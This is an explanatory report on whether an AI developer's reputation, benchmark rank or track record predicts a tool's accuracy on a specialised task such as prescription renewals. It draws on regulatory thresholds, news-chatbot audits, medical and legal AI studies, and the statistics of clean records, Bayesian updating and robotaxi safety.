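| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
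| California's SB 53 | Those among them with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models exceed these limits. The number of operations needed to train a model is about six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text, often a word or less) it is trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is well over the European limit but only about a third of the Californian one. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, far below both limits.

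Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens would take as many operations as the larger one in the example. The European limit creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. The Commission can also classify a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users.

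Lawmakers chose compute because it is easy to measure before anyone has used the model, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. They treated capability as a reason for concern, since a more capable model could do more damage if someone misused it or if it escaped its developer's control. California's revenue limit spares smaller companies the full set of duties and doesn't measure the quality of their models. A place on the European list of systemic-risk models isn't meant as a mark of quality either.

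Defenders of reputation could fairly argue that a developer is more accountable for its general conduct if it must test its models, report incidents and publish a safety plan. This extra scrutiny does not help the clinic much with renewals, because the duties concern harm on a much larger scale. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model could meet every requirement on biological weapons and cyberattacks and still recommend the wrong dose for patients with poor kidney function.

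### The duty to declare accuracy

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems come much closer to what the clinic needs. The Act defines these systems mainly by their use. They include systems for screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams, as well as AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. Developers must make these systems accurate enough for their purpose. They must also give buyers instructions that state how accurate the system is, how they measured its accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for.

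These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. European law began imposing duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models in August 2025, about two years before it will require anyone to declare accuracy.

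A declared accuracy also falls short of a verified track record. The developer chooses the measure and usually runs the tests, before the product goes on sale and on cases that may not resemble the buyer's. For many of the listed uses, no outside body has to check the result. Medical devices often need an outside assessment, which should make their figures more reliable. But the assessor may review the developer's evidence without counting errors in a working clinic.

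A developer's duties depend on what it sells the product for. If the small firm sold its renewals tool in Europe, it would probably have to declare the tool's accuracy, since software that guides treatment generally counts as a medical device there. The famous laboratory, which sells a general assistant, has duties about catastrophic risks because of its size, but it doesn't have to say how often the assistant gets renewals right. If a clinic adapted the assistant for renewals on its own initiative, the law might treat the clinic as the provider and require it to work out and declare the accuracy itself.

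## Whether reputation and benchmark rank predict accuracy in a domain

The clinic would have to guess how well the famous laboratory's assistant handles renewals, based on the laboratory's name and the assistant's benchmark rank. That guess would be good if well-known developers and top-ranked models also tended to be the most accurate on narrow tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this on prescription renewals. Several groups have tested it on news by asking rival chatbots the same questions, and other researchers have checked products that respected companies sell to hospitals and law firms.

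### Six chatbots on the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected new articles from six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. From each day's articles, an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per region about specific details, such as a figure or a place. This produced 2,100 questions and, across the six chatbots, 12,600 answers. The researchers left web search on, as it is for ordinary users.

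They also ran a smaller test in English, in which they slipped one false detail into each question. The table shows both results.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Questions with a false detail answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 46.0% |
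| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 69.0% | not tested |

Neither popularity nor model size reliably predicted accuracy. ChatGPT has by far the most users, but GPT-5 came last among the five leading models, making a mistake about once in every 7 questions, compared with once in 22 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, although GPT-5 beat the older and smaller GPT-4o mini by 16 points.

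In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, more people trusted ChatGPT than Gemini, the reverse of their order in the audit. The comparison is loose because respondents lived in six countries, judged the brands in general and answered months before the audit. It shows only that the most trusted brand is not necessarily the most accurate.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the language. The six chatbots averaged 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages, and every one did worst in Hindi. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. The chatbots read Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages on the same subject with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's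 merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English page that gave 10% to 12% and answered 10%. Failed or misdirected searches caused more than 70% of all errors, so a buyer who looked only at the developer or the model would have missed the main source of error.

The chatbots' scores differed much more when the questions contained false details. One altered question credited a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, when the article had credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot could answer correctly by working out the correct facts or by choosing an option that said there was too little information. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. With six options, guessing would have given about 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Patients also misremember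 doses and dates, so a renewals tool that does well on tidy charts could have the same weakness.

Suzgun and colleagues list several reasons for caution:

- Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and then came first. The researchers think any advantage was within about one point, which is enough to explain its lead over Grok but not its 1.9-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro.
- Choosing from five answers is easier than writing one. When the chatbots had to write their own answers to one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, although their order stayed the same.
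- The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its articles. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did, so developers that respect the BBC's wishes may have been at a disadvantage.
- All the searches came from computers in the United States, which may have made the Hindi results worse.
- The test with false details used only 100 questions per chatbot, from four days of English news.

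A company that respects a publisher's wishes deserves a better reputation, but complying with the BBC's restrictions may have lowered accuracy here. Compliance cannot explain all of GPT-5's deficit, since Claude cited the BBC just as rarely and scored five points higher.

### The same products in other tests of news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a test that relied on human reviewers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from their audiences' searches. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted the blocks for the test, which removed one of the problems with the Stanford audit.

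The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorial comment wrongly attributed to a broadcaster. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the report's counts and excludes misquotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
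|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini looks far worse than the others in the first column because it often left out or misdescribed its sources, but it had the fewest serious factual errors. With misquotations included, all four assistants had serious accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. A reader who heard only the 76% figure would conclude that Gemini got most of its facts wrong, so a reputation based on that figure would mislead anyone who cared mainly about accuracy.

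The journalists worked for broadcasters in dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles, so they may have judged harshly. Hiding the products' names should have kept the journalists from favouring one over another, unless they recognised a product's style.

A third test produced yet another ranking. Forum AI, an evaluation company, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports accuracy scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Grok had nearly topped the Stanford audit three months earlier, and ChatGPT's model had trailed the other leading ones.

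The three tests used different versions, questions and standards, so their results do not contradict one another. They suggest that "news" is too broad to count as one domain. Finding a figure in this morning's paper and explaining an election fairly are separate tasks, and a product can be good at only one of them.

### A hospital warning system and legal research tools

Hospitals and law firms often buy AI systems from companies with decades of experience in their field. The reputations of these companies might predict accuracy better than those of general AI developers. Two studies tested such companies' products.

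Epic sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use, and hundreds of hospitals had also adopted its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its own documents, Epic put the model's performance between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert setting they studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and about seven in eight of those alarms were false.

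Wong and colleagues studied only one hospital system and defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic objected that they had not allowed for the adjustments hospitals make before using the model. In 2022 Epic revised the model, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. Another Michigan team later found that the original version did about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy probably came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. These studies don't show how well the revised version works, but hospitals that trusted Epic's name and published figures would have expected the first version to be far more accurate than it was in Michigan.

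Lawyers have an equally strong reason to trust LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose databases they have used for decades. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, meaning its AI tool would not invent cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested the companies' tools on about 200 legal questions in 2024. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's tool was accurate 65% of the time and hallucinated 17% of the time. For Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool, the figures were 42% and 33%. GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, was accurate 49% of the time and hallucinated 43% of the time.

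The publishers' reputations were somewhat informative, since both tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. But users couldn't have predicted from those reputations that one publisher's tool would hallucinate twice as often as the other's, or that it would give fewer accurate answers than GPT-4. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, on questions typical of its customers, had shown about 90% accuracy.

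Both publishers have since released newer tools, so these error rates are out of date. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with legal research tools from three smaller firms. All four scored higher overall than a group of lawyers, and ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised tools. The largest publishers did not take part.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

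Defenders of reputation can fairly object that a few products prove little, and that in much larger datasets, models that do well on one test usually do well on others.

Researchers use rank correlation to measure how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two tests of mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

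Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Among the 96 configurations that had taken all twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. (A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low effort, so some of the 96 are closely related.) A single number for each configuration, which statisticians call a common factor, could account for 79% of the variation in scores. When psychologists use the same method to look for general intelligence in people's test results, a single factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

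Other data give similar results. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

Zhu's result is especially useful to the defenders because four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The results of these four agreed with those of the academic tests almost as well as with one another. So a model that is good at science questions will probably also do well on simulated office tasks, though the study did not measure performance in a real office.

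A general ranking can predict results on tests that did not contribute to it. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) combined developer-reported scores on up to 148 benchmarks, left out whole families of related tests, and predicted how the models would rank on those tests. The average rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was about 0.8. A well-known developer's model can also lead on narrow expert tests. On the materials research problems in *FrontierMat* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first among five general-purpose models, and it stayed first in 97% of the analyses that resampled the problems.

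The common factor partly reflects release date, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell by 15 percentage points, from 74.5% on the measure he used for this comparison. Even after that adjustment, models that did well in one area had a strong tendency to do well in others.

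The tendency is less certain to hold for a task that developers have ignored. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. One is a single underlying ability, so that any improvement helps with everything. The other is many separate abilities that rise together because developers work to improve them all. If the second explanation is right, a leading laboratory's assistant will be good at renewals only if somebody there has worked on medical tasks of that kind.

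After removing the common factor, Epoch found a weaker pattern that provides some evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well at operating computers and relatively badly at advanced mathematics and images. This fits the company's focus on coding agents, but the pattern was only borderline significant.

Two other results suggest limits to the common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares a general capability score with models' ability on five individual benchmarks. The median rank correlation was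 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10. Most skills follow general ability, but a few hardly do, and the clinic cannot tell in advance whether handling renewals is one of the exceptions.

### Why the top few can still be in the wrong order

Both sides can be right, because a benchmark can correlate strongly with accuracy across many models and still be useless for ranking the best ones. Suppose a general benchmark ranks ten models, and a test on renewals puts them in the same order except that it reverses the top three. The rank correlation is 0.95 across all ten models but −1 among the top three, so a clinic that bought the benchmark's top model would get the one that did worst of the three on renewals.

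The top models are close in general ability, so differences in particular skills can easily change their order. Suppose each model's accuracy in a domain equals its general score plus or minus a deviation of its own, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The table gives the chance, for different gaps in general score, that the model with the higher general score is also more accurate in the domain.

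| Lead in general score | Chance of also being better in the domain |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% |
| 2 points | 64% |
| 5 points | 81% |
| 10 points | 96% |
| 20 points | over 99.9% |

If the general scores of all the models on the market have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between general score and accuracy in the domain is 0.93. Among leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, it is 0.35. The two calculations differ only in the range of models. Epoch AI warns that, in its own figures, benchmarks that include very old models show higher correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

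The 4-point deviation is an assumption, and the real one may be larger. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models' reasoning across languages, found that models typically differed from the average by about 6 points overall, while the typical deviation for a particular model on a particular benchmark was about 12. With a 12-point deviation, a model that leads by 5 points in general score would have only a 62% chance of being better in the domain.

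Similar models can rank differently on a general benchmark than in a particular domain. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports how five models handled long conversations in European languages. LMArena, a leaderboard on which members of the public vote for the better of two answers, put eight of the ten possible pairs of models in the same order as this test. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, matched seven. Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, matched six, and BrowseComp, a test of finding facts online, matched five, the number expected by chance. Five models are too few to prove much.

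*CoEval* (2026) compared six older models in four domains. Three different models ranked first in at least one domain, and the overall leader ranked first in only one. AI models graded the answers, so some of the differences may reflect the graders' biases.

Measurement error makes close rankings even less reliable. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that with 899 questions, gaps of less than about 2 points could be due to chance. Easy tests can also hide large differences. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older test of materials science, but differed by 18.7 points on the harder problems in *FrontierMat*.

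### Consistency and what benchmarks measure

A benchmark score is usually an average over single attempts, but a clinic needs a tool that gets routine cases right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

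The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and variants of each question, the average for these five fell to 86%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models within two points of each other on a single try therefore differed by up to 12 points in consistency, which matters most in routine work.

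Small error rates add up this way outside the laboratory too. Suppose a tool is right about 97% of prescription renewals and errs at random. A patient who renews every 90 days needs about four renewals a year. The chance that all four are right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, so roughly one patient in nine would have at least one wrong decision each year.

The exam probably makes the models look worse than a random set of easy questions would. Google's researchers began each group with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. Pictures also caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters less for a tool that reads text. There is little sign that Google favoured itself, since a competitor's model came first with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

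A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. A test of "clinical reasoning", for example, might mostly reward memory for textbooks. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters*. According to Zhu's summary, only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what their makers claimed, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests or report their best results selectively, which raises a model's rank without making it more accurate in use.

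### Choices that reputation can inform

General rank is most useful for ruling systems out. A clinic would be right to avoid a model that is years old and 20 points behind the leaders, unless someone had shown that it did well on renewals. In the Stanford audit, this rule would have correctly eliminated GPT-4o mini. The developer's name can help similarly if the clinic can infer from it that a product runs on a recent and capable model, or that the company tests its products before release.

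Rank on a general leaderboard is a weak basis for choosing among the leading models. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well twelve models predict what will happen when a company changes something, and compares the results with what happened after real changes. LMArena's ranking put only 60% of the pairs of models in the right order, compared with 67% for ranking by price and about 50% for guessing. RehearsalBench's own ranking did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.92 with the models' performance on the real changes, and the same five models led both rankings. The correlation fell to 0.73 when the researchers left out two changes at American banks, so the exact figure depends on a few cases. Still, the clinic should give much more weight to a model's rank on a test of renewals than to its rank on a general leaderboard.

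The clinic needs a tool's error rate to decide how many renewals to check, and it cannot get that from the developer's name or the tool's benchmark rank. It also cannot tell from them whether the tool works equally well for all patients. Every chatbot in the Stanford audit did worst in Hindi, so choosing the one that did best overall would have reduced a Hindi speaker's risk without closing the gap with other languages.

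The clinic should therefore ask the small firm which model its tool uses. If that model is much weaker than the laboratory's, the clinic has reason to worry that the tool will struggle with unusual patients, even if it did well on the 200 reviewed decisions. If the two models are of similar strength, the laboratory's higher rank is almost no reason to prefer its assistant. The clinic could also ask the reviewers to test the laboratory's assistant on the same 200 charts, so that it has results on renewals for both products.

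## How much a track record proves and how long it stays valid

Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes in the small firm's 200 renewals, the tool could still be making some. If it got one renewal in 200 wrong on average, it would have about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of that size. The clinic therefore needs to know how high the tool's error rate could be despite a clean record.

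### What a clean record rules out

If a tool gets a proportion *p* of renewals wrong, each renewal has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right. As long as the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that *n* renewals are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

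(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves, and applies it to samples of more than 30.

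After 200 cases without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.5%, which is still above the 1% at which checking every renewal stops being worthwhile. After 250, the number in the first phase of Utah's pilot, it is 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. A single mistake raises the number of cases needed by more than half.

| Mistakes found in *n* cases | 95% upper limit on error rate | Cases needed for a limit of 1% | Cases needed for a limit of 0.1% |
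|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 780 | 7,800 |

These figures assume that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only 80%, finding no mistakes in 250 cases is consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%, rather than 1.2%.

The limit is also deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when someone combines several risks. Suppose a renewals tool has one component that reads the chart and another that chooses the dose, and each has 300 clean cases of its own. Each component's limit is 1%, so adding them gives 2%. But if both components really failed 1% of the time, the chance of two clean records would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the sum is far more cautious than the 5% convention intends. The paper also warns against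 mixing methods in a comparison. A clinic would do that if it compared one tool's upper limit with another tool's observed error rate.

### Telling two tools apart

It takes many more cases to show that one good tool is better than another. Suppose one is right 95% of the time and the other 97%, and reviewers check *n* cases for each. Luck will move both scores. The typical size of its effect on the difference between them, called the standard error, is

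√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ *n*]

Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the tools were equally good, they would then raise a false alarm 5% of the time (5% significance). They also want a good chance of noticing a difference that exists. To have an 80% chance (80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting 0.02 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

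*n* = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

So the reviewers need about 1,500 cases for each tool. The number depends mainly on the size of the gap, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| Accuracy of the two tools | Cases needed for each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 97% | 190 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 |
| 96% and 97% | 5,300 |

A record of 200 cases can show that one tool is much worse than another. But if two tools are 95% and 97% accurate, reviewers with 200 cases for each would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference.

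The reviewers can save work by giving both tools the same charts, since only the charts that one tool gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose both tools are wrong on the same 2% of charts, the first alone is wrong on another 3%, and the second alone is wrong on another 1%. About 780 shared charts would then be enough to tell the tools apart. With only 200, the reviewers would expect the first tool alone to be wrong on about six charts and the second alone on about two, a split that could easily be luck.

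### Combining reputation with the record

The clinic had an opinion of both developers before anyone tested their products. It can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an opinion with new evidence, to combine that opinion with the test results.

The clinic starts by expressing its opinion of each tool as imaginary cases. Suppose it expects the famous laboratory's assistant to be right on 95% of renewals, and is as sure of this as if it had seen 20 cases, 19 right and 1 wrong. It expects 80% from the unknown firm's tool but is much less sure, so it treats that opinion as worth 5 cases, 4 right and 1 wrong.

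Bayes' rule then takes each accuracy the tool might have and multiplies how plausible it seemed beforehand by the probability of the new results if the tool had that accuracy. For a tool with accuracy *a*, the probability of *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones is proportional to *aˢ*(1 − *a*)*ᶠ*. An opinion expressed as imaginary cases has the same mathematical form, and multiplying two such expressions adds their exponents. The clinic can therefore just add the imaginary cases to the real ones:

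estimated accuracy = (imaginary right + real right) ÷ (imaginary total + real total)

Suppose the reviewers test both products on the same 200 charts, and the clinic looks at the results after the first ten and again at the end.

| | Laboratory's assistant | Small firm's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 19 of 20 (95%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Right in first 10 charts | 8 | 9 |
| Estimate after 10 | (19 + 8) ÷ (20 + 10) = 90.0% | (4 + 9) ÷ (5 + 10) = 86.7% |
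| Right in all 200 charts | 170 | 188 |
| Estimate after 200 | (19 + 170) ÷ (20 + 200) = 85.9% | (4 + 188) ÷ (5 + 200) = 93.7% |

After ten charts, the small firm's tool has the better score, but the laboratory's assistant still has the higher estimate because ten real cases do not outweigh the 20 imaginary ones. But the same calculation gives only a 61% chance that the assistant is more accurate, if the two sets of results are independent. After 200 charts, the chance that the small firm's tool is more accurate is above 99%, and the laboratory's reputation accounts for only 20 of the 220 cases behind the assistant's estimate.

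The starting weights are a matter of judgement, so it is worth changing them to see which conclusions survive.

| Starting opinion | After 10 charts: laboratory, small firm | After 200 charts: laboratory, small firm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90.0%, 86.7% | 85.9%, 93.7% |
| Laboratory's 95% worth only 5 cases | 85.0%, 86.7% | 85.2%, 93.7% |
| Laboratory's 95% worth 200 cases | 94.3%, 86.7% | 90.0%, 93.7% |
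| Small firm's 80% worth 50 cases | 90.0%, 81.7% | 85.9%, 91.2% |

After ten charts, the laboratory stays ahead only if its reputation is worth more than 8 cases. After 200 charts, the small firm leads in every row. To reverse that order, the laboratory's reputation would have to be worth about 1,300 cases, which would leave the clinic little reason to review charts.

The clinic can also use evidence to estimate how much weight the reputation deserves. Suppose products from well-known laboratories average 95% in narrow domains, but individual products typically differ from this average by *d*. The reputation then counts as about 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ *d*² − 1 cases. If the typical difference is 5 points, it counts as 18 cases, close to the 20 in the example. If the difference were 12 points, as *DEPART* found for individual models on individual benchmarks, it would count as only about two.

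It seems right to include a developer's reputation in the calculation, provided that the clinic writes down its opinion before it sees the results and doesn't count the same evidence twice. Some readers will object to including it at all, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that leaving such information out has its own problems. Statisticians have several starting points meant to express ignorance, and these can disagree. After 200 clean cases, starting with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer gives an expected error rate of 0.5%, while starting with half of each gives 0.25%. The paper recommends using all the available information and being "candid" instead of "conservative".

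The small firm's tool is the better product, but it made 12 mistakes in 200 renewals, so its true error rate is probably between 3% and 10%. That is high enough that the clinic should go on checking every renewal.

### When the tool changes

The reviewers tested one version of the small firm's tool. If the firm replaces the model next month, the clinic could give the old cases full weight, partial weight or none.

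Robotaxi companies update their software often, and there is already disagreement over whether miles driven on older versions should count towards their safety records. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, according to *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, also doubts that a record spanning versions 1.0 to 3.0 can fairly be compared with human driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that safety researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking.

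A clinic can compromise by discounting the old record. If the previous version got 960 of 1,000 renewals right and the clinic gives those cases 10% weight, they count as 96 right out of 100. Suppose the new version then gets 45 of its first 50 right. The combined estimate is (96 + 45) ÷ (100 + 50), or 94.0%. With the old cases at full weight, it would have been 95.7%, barely below the previous version's 96%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies a related idea to insuring robotaxi fleets whose operating conditions change.

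The right discount depends on how much updates usually change the tool's accuracy. If a tool is about 96% accurate and an update typically moves that figure up or down by 2 points, 1,000 old cases are about as informative to the clinic as 88 new ones, so 10% is a reasonable weight. But 10,000 old cases would be worth only about 95 new ones, because the extra cases don't reduce the uncertainty about what the update changed. A firm with a very large record therefore shouldn't get credit for 10% of it after every update.

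A model may be replaced before reviewers have checked enough cases to show that its error rate is low. Suppose a laboratory released four models in seven weeks and a renewals tool switched to each one. Reviewers who checked 50 cases a week would see about 88 cases per version. Even if all 88 were right, the error rate could be as high as 3.4%. A firm could skip some releases and keep one version for six weeks, which would give reviewers time to check 300 cases. If all 300 were right, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 1%.

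Testing an update can justify giving the old record more weight. The easiest test is to run the new version on the old charts, whose correct answers the reviewers already know. Suppose it gives a different answer on 20 of the 1,000 charts, correcting 14 old mistakes and making 6 new ones. The reviewers need to check only those 20 answers, and they can be fairly confident that the update has not made the tool much worse on charts of this kind. They should repeat the run, because the same version can answer differently the next time. The developer also must not have trained the new version on those charts, because the tool might have memorised the answers.

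Old charts contain only situations that have come up, so the clinic should also want results on invented dangerous cases, such as a pregnant patient or a harmful combination of drugs, with a pass mark that the firm sets before the test. For a week or two, the clinic could run both versions on every new request while acting only on the old version's recommendations. A doctor would review the cases where the two versions disagreed. This can reveal problems caused by how patients now phrase their requests or by a new connection to the clinic's records.

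If the tool stays accurate through many updates, this suggests to the clinic that the developer's release process catches bad ones. But the rule of three applies to updates too. After 20 in a row without a bad one, the rate of bad updates could still be as high as one in seven.

### When the patients or the task change

A track record can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed. If the clinic begins using the tool to start new prescriptions, its record on renewals isn't direct evidence of how well it will do. The record is also little help if the clinic moves from adults to children, or if new medical guidelines change which answers are correct. If doctors stop checking the tool's decisions, a record that counts decisions they had already corrected can't show how the tool will do alone, because it measures the doctors and the tool together.

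Other changes require only a recalculation. Suppose the tool is right for 98% of patients under 65 and 90% of older ones. At a clinic where 80% of patients are under 65, its accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 90%, or 96.4%. At a clinic where only 30% are under 65, it is 92.4%. A buyer can work this out if the record gives results for each group, but not if the firm publishes only the overall 96.4%. Each group also needs enough cases. If a record of 200 cases includes 40 older patients, even 40 right answers for them would be consistent with a true error rate of about 7% in that group.

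### Rare, severe failures in self-driving cars

Reviewers would need 30,000 renewals without an error to show that a tool approves a fatal combination of drugs no more than once in 10,000 renewals. A clinic that handles 10,000 renewals a year would take three years to collect that many. Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale, and their records are now long enough to show how much reviewers can establish by counting cases.

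In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

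That calculation assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock found that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer fleet would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse than the human rate.

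Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

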